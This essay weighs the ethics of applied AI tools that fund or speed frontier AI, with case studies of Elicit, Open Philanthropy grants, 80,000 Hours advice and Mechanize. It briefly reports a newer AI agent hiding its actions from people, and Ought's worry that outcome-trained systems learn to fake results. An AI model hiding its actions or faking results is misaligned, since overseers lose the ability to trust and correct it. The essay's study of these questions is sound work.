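Some moral views forbid people to take part in wrongdoing even if they make no difference to the result. Parfit also lists as a mistake judging an act only by its own effects, ignoring what it does together with other people's acts. He imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. Neither made a difference, but both acted wrongly because together they killed someone. He defined the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without that limit, he noted, the group could include people who had nothing to do with the harm.

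The limit is hard to apply to AI. If the few people who run frontier companies could stop frontier research by themselves, the smallest group that could stop it contains only them. The limit then excuses tool makers who make no difference on their own, but it also excuses individual engineers who train the models and could easily be replaced. Few critics of capabilities work would excuse those engineers. Parfit recognised that his definition needed more work for cases in which several groups would be large enough.

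Another objection is that it is wrong to benefit a wrongdoer. Budolfson argued that buffers weaken this objection too, because a farm gains nothing from a shopper whose purchase doesn't change its sales. But the search service pays the frontier company directly, so each payment raises the company's revenue by a known amount, whether or not the company then spends more on research. If frontier research is wrong, the objection is therefore easier to make against the service than against a person who buys a chicken.

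This view also needs a limit. McMullen and Halteman discussed the example of a phone bill that helps pay the wages phone company staff spend on meat. They estimated that a $100 phone bill leads to about 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs, and concluded that nobody in a modern economy can avoid such links completely. The crop-disease team is in a similar position if the shop that sold it a laptop pays for ChatGPT. A reasonable limit would count the search service's fees and the training tasks but not the laptop.

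A person who objects to taking part may also deny that good results excuse it. In the comments on the cancellation post, adekcz compared paying OpenAI to do useful work with an animal activist's eating factory-farmed meat to save time for helping animals. But adekcz had switched to a paid Claude subscription because they trusted Anthropic more. Their objection was therefore to OpenAI's conduct, and a person who considers all frontier research wrong would have to refuse to pay either company.

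### A rule that everyone could follow

People also judge small acts by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Rule consequentialism, a more systematic version of this test, judges acts by the set of rules that would have the best results if everyone followed it. Kagan rejected both approaches because they can condemn an act that does no harm.

A rule that allows any small contribution is a poor one, because a frontier company can earn billions of dollars from customers who each pay very little. To this extent, the strict critics' claim that excuses add up is sensible. But a rule against frontier work would stop frontier research just as well as a rule against all AI work, and it would let farmers keep the crop-disease app, as most campaigners for a halt intend.

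"No frontier work" is therefore the better rule if everyone follows it, although "no AI work" has a clearer boundary. A company that begins with a harmless product and later trains its own models could keep telling itself that it hasn't reached the frontier.

The harder problem is that frontier companies don't follow the rule. A stricter rule would forbid people to do frontier work or to pay or supply anyone who does. If everyone complied, the ban on paying and supplying would burden no one, because there would be no frontier developers to refuse. When companies don't comply, the ban cuts off some of their money. The stricter rule would allow the classifier and the hospital tool if the model's developer isn't working at the frontier, but it would not allow the training tasks or the search service.

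If only some people follow the stricter rule, doctors who use the search service would lose access to the best models, and frontier companies might hardly notice. A rule based on results could allow payments when a tool's benefits exceed its average harm, and everyone could follow it without making the world worse. This rule would be harder to enforce, because tool makers would be judging their own products.

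### Paying to cancel the harm

Some people keep paying for AI and donate to make up for it. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Ladish (2023) planned to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and promised to donate the same amount, half to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and half to GovAI, a research centre that works on AI regulation.

Ladish thought OpenAI was reckless, but also that people worried about AI risk would be at a disadvantage without its tools, including in alignment and policy work. Offsetting the harm seemed better to him than contributing to it and doing nothing, and he thought an offset would help people notice what they were contributing to.

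The usual objection to offsetting is that a donor with a fixed charity budget should spend all of it where it does the most good. Suppose someone gives $1,000 a year to the best charity they know. If they move $240 of that to AI safety to offset a ChatGPT subscription, and AI safety is a less effective cause, the move makes the world worse. The subscription may be a reason to give an extra $240, but that money should also go to the best charity, because subscribing doesn't change which charity is best.

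Ladish thought this was a decent point and replied that a public offset can help people coordinate. Because it costs money, it shows others that the donor takes a particular harm seriously, just as being vegan or vegetarian can. This reply works only if other people see the donation and some of them follow the example.

Nobody knows the right amount to donate to offset a subscription. Ladish had no principled reason for matching the subscription dollar for dollar, but thought people could easily settle on that figure. One critic thought money helped OpenAI more than it helped alignment, which was short of ideas and talent. Another commenter would gladly have given OpenAI $20 if a charitable fund for reducing long-term risks received $1. That is 5 cents per dollar, close to Dickens's median estimate of 6 cents and far below the mean of 87 cents.

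Offsetting an AI subscription differs from offsetting meat because AI risk is shared. A person who eats a chicken and donates to an animal charity may help many chickens, but not the one they ate. A donation that lowers the risk of extinction as much as the subscription raised it leaves everyone about as safe as before. Offsetting a subscription therefore doesn't sacrifice one victim to help another, but one can still object that the donor took part in something wrong.

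Offsetting also depends on whether safety groups can use the money well. If every customer of OpenAI and Anthropic donated as much to safety groups as they paid the companies, the groups would receive about $108 billion a year at the payment rate of the third quarter of 2026. The field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, so it could not spend that much well. The first few donors could do much more good per dollar than later ones.

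The price of an offset could affect how many doctors the charity with the $100,000 bill can help. If it had no other money, spending a dollar on offsets for every dollar of its bill would cut the number of questions it can answer from 830,000 a year to 415,000. At 6 cents per dollar, it could still answer about 783,000. Moving its easier questions to an open-weight model might be better, because nobody would have to guess the value of an offset.

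## How effective altruist organisations have decided

Organisations linked to effective altruism have had to decide about products, grants and jobs without knowing how much any of them would speed up AI. A non-profit went ahead with a research assistant, a large funder paid for tests of AI agents, and a careers organisation set rules for which jobs to advertise. Former Epoch AI staff made the most disputed decision when they founded a company to sell training environments.

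### Elicit and the argument from equal usefulness

Ought, a non-profit with ten staff in 2022, built Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts their findings. Elicit closely resembles the literature search service among the five example tools, but Ought also meant it to make AI safer. A developer can train a system by rewarding good final results, but a system trained only on results may learn to fake them. Ought therefore preferred to break a job into steps that people understand and to check each step. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, Elicit might look for the paragraphs about placebos and then check each one for a statement that there was a placebo.

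When Ought described its plans on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, a reader asked whether Elicit might speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Ought replied that it expected to reduce existential risk overall, even if Elicit contributed something to capabilities. It argued that anyone who feared a large contribution must think Elicit was very useful to researchers, and should therefore expect it to help safety research a lot too.

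This argument makes it unlikely that Elicit would do great harm and almost no good, but it doesn't show whether the harm or the good would be larger. To test the argument, suppose that Elicit makes research in both fields 10% faster in the earlier example, where a safety method is eight years away and a dangerous system is six. The table gives the results in months, first if research alone determines when AGI arrives, and then if research accounts for 30% of progress towards it.

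| | Safety method ready | AGI arrives | Method late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Elicit | 96 | 72 | 24 |
| Research is all of AI progress | 87.3 | 65.5 | 21.8 |
| Research is 30% of AI progress | 87.3 | 69.9 | 17.4 |

Equal help makes the method less late in both cases because it saves more time on the longer job. A research assistant also speeds up AI progress less if that progress depends on chips too. But everyone else preparing for AGI loses 6.5 months in one case and 2.1 months in the other.

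Safety research gains 8.7 months either way. Elicit does more good than harm only if the harm of losing a month before AGI is less than 1.3 times the benefit of gaining a month of safety research, or less than 4.2 times if research is only 30% of progress. The commenter on Conjecture's essay, probably Christiano, guessed that the harm was ten times the benefit. If so, helping safety and capabilities research equally is harmful, and Elicit would have to help safety researchers considerably more.

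Ought promised to concentrate on safety research, especially conceptual work, though it admitted that it was not yet doing this very well. It also planned to favour more altruistic people when choosing whom to work with and give access to. It noted that a non-profit has no obligation to make a commercially successful product. It added in its *AMA*, a question-and-answer session that August, that a for-profit company would probably find it harder to balance users' wishes against alignment research.

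Thirteen months later, Elicit became a for-profit company. Ought (2023) announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a business committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Most of Ought's staff moved to the new company. Ought kept a stake in it but expected to do very little itself for the next few years. Three board members with no conflict of interest decided on the sale, with help from non-profit lawyers and an independent valuation. They wanted Elicit to be able to raise money and grow, and considered the stake a good return for Ought.

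The three were Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later co-wrote Forethought's paper on protective AI tools. They were financially independent of the company but sympathetic to its purpose. They thought it might be important for AI's ability to help people find good answers to always be as advanced as technology allowed, which is a reason to develop that ability quickly.

Elicit grew from about 10,000 monthly users in August 2022 to more than 200,000 by September 2023. It raised $9 million in that first round, and its investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Elicit listed OpenAI among the companies whose researchers used it. Those researchers may have worked on safety, but Elicit no longer seemed to be choosing its users by how altruistic they were. In February 2025, Elicit raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. It then had more than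 400,000 monthly users and planned to expand beyond academic research.

Elicit's focus on safety researchers also faded. In October 2023, it described its two main contributions to AI safety as strengthening people's reasoning in general and pioneering ways to supervise a model's steps. Neither requires safety researchers to use the product. Its website now advertises to drug companies, medical device makers and consumer goods firms.

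Google released a general research assistant called Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI released another with the same name two months later. This supports Ought's prediction that Elicit would add little to capabilities compared with organisations that pursue them directly. But OpenAI trained its assistant with end-to-end reinforcement learning, the approach Ought wanted the field to avoid, which counts against Ought's hope that developers would copy Elicit's way of checking each step.

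Elicit's founders still see a role for a more transparent tool. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, they discussed how to make evidence and reasoning easier to inspect as frontier models become more powerful and less transparent. There is some evidence that a specialised tool can also give better advice. On a test of difficult decisions in drug development, Elicit's research agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations and Claude Opus 5 covered 68.8%. The lead is modest, and Elicit designed the test.

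Ought's decision now looks reasonable, but mainly because most of Elicit's users probably don't work on AI. Saving a biologist an hour or two a week is a benefit regardless of the balance between safety and capabilities. The two assurances about that balance, non-profit status and a focus on safety researchers, did not last. A developer's promise about who will use its product is weak evidence unless the developer is bound by something other than its own intentions.

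### A survey to guard against one funder's mistake

In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, planned to pay researchers to test what language model agents could do. Ajeya Cotra, who led the plan, expected the tests to make powerful AI arrive sooner, because they might reveal commercial uses that attract investment or help researchers improve models faster. She thought they would still do more good than harm, by convincing people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and by letting companies and governments require precautions once a model reached a certain level of ability.

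Cotra worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take the same action on their own, whoever most overestimates its value is most likely to act, so a bad project may go ahead even though most of them would have rejected it.

If ten funders each have a 20% chance of mistakenly thinking a harmful project is good, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them funds it is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). If the project needed approval from at least six of the ten, the chance would be only about 0.6%. A funder can get much of this protection by asking the others what they think and following the majority.

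Cotra sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to include academics, policy specialists, staff of AI companies and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thirty replied:

| Overall view of the plan | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive or leaning positive | 25 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
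| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply opposed the plan, a majority (25 of the 47) would still have been in favour. But the respondents were less comfortable than the totals suggest. Only 16 liked the idea at first, while 11 felt torn.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four who had no idea. He feared that tests would give people a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for responding when they showed that a model was dangerous. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive but thought a lot depended on how much work on frontier agents the money funded. He would have objected to a $5 million training run, but thought runs costing less than about $1 million were probably good on balance.

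A critic argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the recipients herself and began her message with "I want to launch". The survey wasn't anonymous, so someone who hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy might hesitate to tell a senior member of its staff that her project was harmful. The critic took no position on the project itself.

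The choice of recipients is the more serious weakness. Asking other people protects against the curse only if their mistakes are at least partly independent, and people who have worked in the same small field for years share colleagues, funders and arguments. If all 47 had overestimated the value of tests for the same reason, the survey would have shown the same large majority. Cotra recognised that the result depended on whom she asked, but thought that such a large majority would hold under many reasonable changes to the list. That is probably true within the field, but the survey is weak evidence of what the public, or campaigners for a halt, would have decided.

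Still, the survey was a real attempt to let other people stop the project. Conjecture had complained that the least cautious group tends to decide for everyone, and few builders of applied tools have asked even a friendly panel for permission. Cotra was also open about a conflict of interest. She was married to Christiano, whose organisation included a team that tested dangerous capabilities, so that team could not apply for the money.

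### Two grants and the OpenDevin complaint

Open Philanthropy invited applications in November 2023 for grants of $300,000 to $3 million. Its announcement, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, ruled out projects to build more capable agents or tools, and suggested that some researchers could reduce the risk of advancing capabilities by keeping their tests private. But researchers who write a test for agents have to run some agents on it, and Open Philanthropy accepted that they might improve an agent's design while doing so.

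By July 2024 Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million and closed the programme. That month defun (2024), a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were developing AI agents. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a project under Karthik Narasimhan, and Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for work under Graham Neubig, a co-founder of the company behind OpenDevin, a free coding agent.

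According to Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University benchmark for web based tasks*, the Carnegie Mellon grant paid for a test of how well language models do web-based work for software engineers, managers and accountants. It was not a grant to OpenDevin. The Princeton grant also paid for a test, this one of software engineering.

The Carnegie Mellon grant probably led to *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which thanks Open Philanthropy for its support. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours on a simulated software company with 175 tasks, such as filling in spreadsheets and asking simulated colleagues for information. The best model they tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30% of the tasks. Most of the effort seems to have gone into the test, as Open Philanthropy intended.

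OpenDevin, which had changed its name to OpenHands by then, may still have gained something. Most of the published results came from running models in the OpenHands agent, and the researchers described its failures in enough detail to show developers what to fix. On many tasks, for instance, the agent got stuck because it couldn't close a welcome message on a website.

The larger effect may be on what frontier companies work on. *TheAgentCompany* found that models did better at software engineering than at office jobs most people would find easier. It suggested that developers had concentrated on programming partly because several well-known tests measured it. One of its examples was SWE-bench, which Narasimhan had helped to write before the Princeton grant. If the paper is right, a popular test of office work could lead companies to make their models better at it. Cotra expected this harm,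 and a rule against building agents doesn't prevent it.

One commenter on defun's post thought "advancing capabilities" too crude a label, because capabilities work includes some of the best and some of the worst things people could be doing. The commenter accepted that funding one part of a professor's work might subsidise a more harmful part, but was less worried about this with tests, because a funder can easily see whether the professor has delivered a good one. They were still mildly sceptical of the grants, because many such projects turn out to be underwhelming.

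Private investors later gave the agent much more than Open Philanthropy could have. Even if the whole Carnegie Mellon grant had gone to OpenDevin, it would have equalled about 3% of the $18.8 million investment reported in OpenHands' *We’ve Just Raised $18.8M to Build the Open Standard*. The company also reports there that about a third of its engineers work on advancing coding agents and that it publishes all of their research. An early grant can matter more than its size suggests, but this project evidently didn't depend on charity.

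### What 80,000 Hours recommends and advertises

80,000 Hours has revised the career review that drew on its anonymous survey. The new version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), was last substantially updated in August 2024. It recommends some safety, security and governance jobs at frontier companies. It advises people to avoid most other jobs there, including sales, marketing and fundraising, unless they trust a company's leadership enough to feel very good about helping it succeed.

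80,000 Hours considers it "pretty reasonable", as a rule of thumb, to avoid work if "a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world on a huge scale, until somebody works out how to build such AI safely. It doesn't think the rule settles every case. The rule is much milder than a ban on any contribution, because it covers only work that has acceleration as a primary effect. It allows the hospital's summary tool, whose primary effect is less paperwork. The firm that sells training tasks would break the rule, because its customers pay it to speed up frontier models.

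80,000 Hours is also less concerned about applied products than about larger models. It reports a general view that work after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning or building applications, is less likely to speed up transformative AI directly. Its suggested alternatives to working at a frontier company include firms that build AI products without bringing transformative AI closer, and it notes that some of these firms make socially beneficial tools for medicine or decision-making.

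Grouping applications with fine-tuning makes less sense now than it did in 2024. That year, 80,000 Hours expected the next models to improve mainly through greater scale, better data and better algorithms. Since then, reinforcement learning after initial training has become a major source of progress. A crop-disease app and a set of graded accounting problems both fall outside a model's initial training, but only the accounting problems make the next frontier model stronger.

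The advice on sales jobs also fits awkwardly with the advice on product companies. Suppose a salesperson at a frontier company persuades a search service to sign a $2 million contract. 80,000 Hours would probably have advised against the salesperson's job, but it might recommend the job of the manager who signs for the service, even though both help send the same $2 million to the frontier company. The advice can still be consistent, because the salesperson's whole job is to bring in such contracts, while the manager is buying something that helps doctors or chemists. But that reasoning requires weighing a tool's benefits against the fees paid to the frontier company, and the review gives no method for doing so.

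80,000 Hours is sceptical of the argument that somebody else would do the job anyway. A company presumably offers someone a job because it expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself, even if the harm would happen anyway. The review quotes respondent 8's estimate that one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the field. It warns that people can use such arguments to justify unethical acts, but considers rejecting them in every case too dogmatic.

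80,000 Hours applies a narrower rule to its job board. A staff member explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the board does not advertise capabilities roles at frontier companies and tries to list only jobs that can really improve safety. It also does not list harmful jobs, even if a conscientious person might do less damage in them than someone else would, because that would be "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It would also not list a job in which someone could do good only by doing the work badly.

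The explanation was a reply to a critic who had seen dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on the board. The critic thought that even the safety jobs mostly improved the companies' reputations, and that nobody should work for such a reckless industry. Another commenter said that the companies would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better for safety-conscious people to have them. The board's rule doesn't rely on that argument, since it requires a job to be good in itself.

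The rule also doesn't cover applied companies. An opening at the literature search service would have to pass only the general test that the job does good, and whoever reviews the advertisement would have to make that difficult judgement.

80,000 Hours has a connection to Anthropic, one of the companies it assesses. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses this, and its warnings about frontier jobs are unflattering to both companies. Readers still have some reason to judge for themselves whether helping an unusually responsible company move faster could reduce the danger, as 80,000 Hours suggests.

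### Mechanize and the rejection of the argument

Former Epoch AI staff founded Mechanize in 2025 to sell training environments, aiming to eventually automate all work. Mechanize is a real version of the example firm that sells accounting tasks, so the same objections apply.

The dispute was more bitter because the founders had worked at Epoch AI. People worried about AI risk had relied on Epoch's research and helped to pay for it, and some felt that their support had trained people who then sped up AI. A prominent effective altruist publicly called one founder a "sellout and traitor". The founder replied that this was how a cult behaves, and that slowing AI down had become a sacred value in a movement that was supposed to follow evidence.

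Most builders of applied tools defend themselves by arguing that their contribution is small. This founder didn't need to, because they thought faster AI was probably good. They gave several reasons:

- No single AI is likely to become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments. AIs with goals of their own would more probably seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, to the benefit of both.
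- GPT-4's apparently ethical behaviour is evidence that alignment is not very hard. People can judge an AI slightly smarter than themselves, because checking work is usually easier than doing it, and can then use that AI to help align the next one.
- Governments usually regulate new technologies too much, so extra campaigning for AI regulation is likely to make things worse.
- AIs that are conscious and share many human concepts may deserve some influence over the future, even if their values differ from ours.
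- Faster progress could bring enormous benefits to people alive today, including cures for ageing.

The founder would probably refuse a cure for ageing that raised the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, but expected the real choices to be much less extreme.

If these claims are right, the first two premises of the case against capabilities work are false. It then doesn't matter whether a tool is narrow or general, or how much money it brings a frontier company. Evidence that Mechanize speeds up AI would show only that the company is achieving its aim.

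The most specific objection was to the claim that people can use each AI to align the next. A commenter pointed to a study in which weaker models supervised stronger ones. Using a chain of increasingly large models helped with chess puzzles, but not with judging which chatbot answers people would prefer. The commenter doubted that GPT-4 was aligned or capable enough to do better. The optimism based on GPT-4's good behaviour has also weakened, now that a newer agent has hidden its actions from people. The commenter also named synthetic biology as a technology that governments regulate too little.

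Mechanize could also make the more common excuse, that frontier developers would have many other suppliers if it closed. But 80,000 Hours' reply to job seekers applies here. Mechanize's founders presumably believe their environments are better than their competitors', and if they are right, frontier models improve faster because Mechanize exists.

### Money for protective tools

None of these decisions directly settled whether effective altruist funders should pay for applied tools. In its 2023 call for tests of agents, Open Philanthropy excluded proposals to apply language models to good causes, such as helping doctors and therapists or translating less common languages. It didn't call such tools dangerous, but it wanted to measure what agents could do, and building a tool for doctors would not have done that.

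Its next call, in February 2025, again paid for measurement, including tests relevant to global catastrophes, research on how to test AI well, and ways for outsiders to get access to models. The team behind a crop-disease app could not have qualified under either call, however small the app's effect on frontier AI. A protective tool, such as a system that screens DNA orders, would not have qualified either, although a test of whether AI can get past the screening might have.

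Some effective altruists think a shortage of builders is holding such tools back. In *Expanding EA's AI Builder Community*, alejoacelas (2025) described leaving several contract jobs to recruit people full-time for the kind of protective work Forethought recommends. Yet they could think of few AI applications, if any, that they wholeheartedly supported. They thought the field lacked people who could build a prototype quickly, try it on users and find out what was needed. One of the projects they kept was a tool that automates background checks on people who order DNA.
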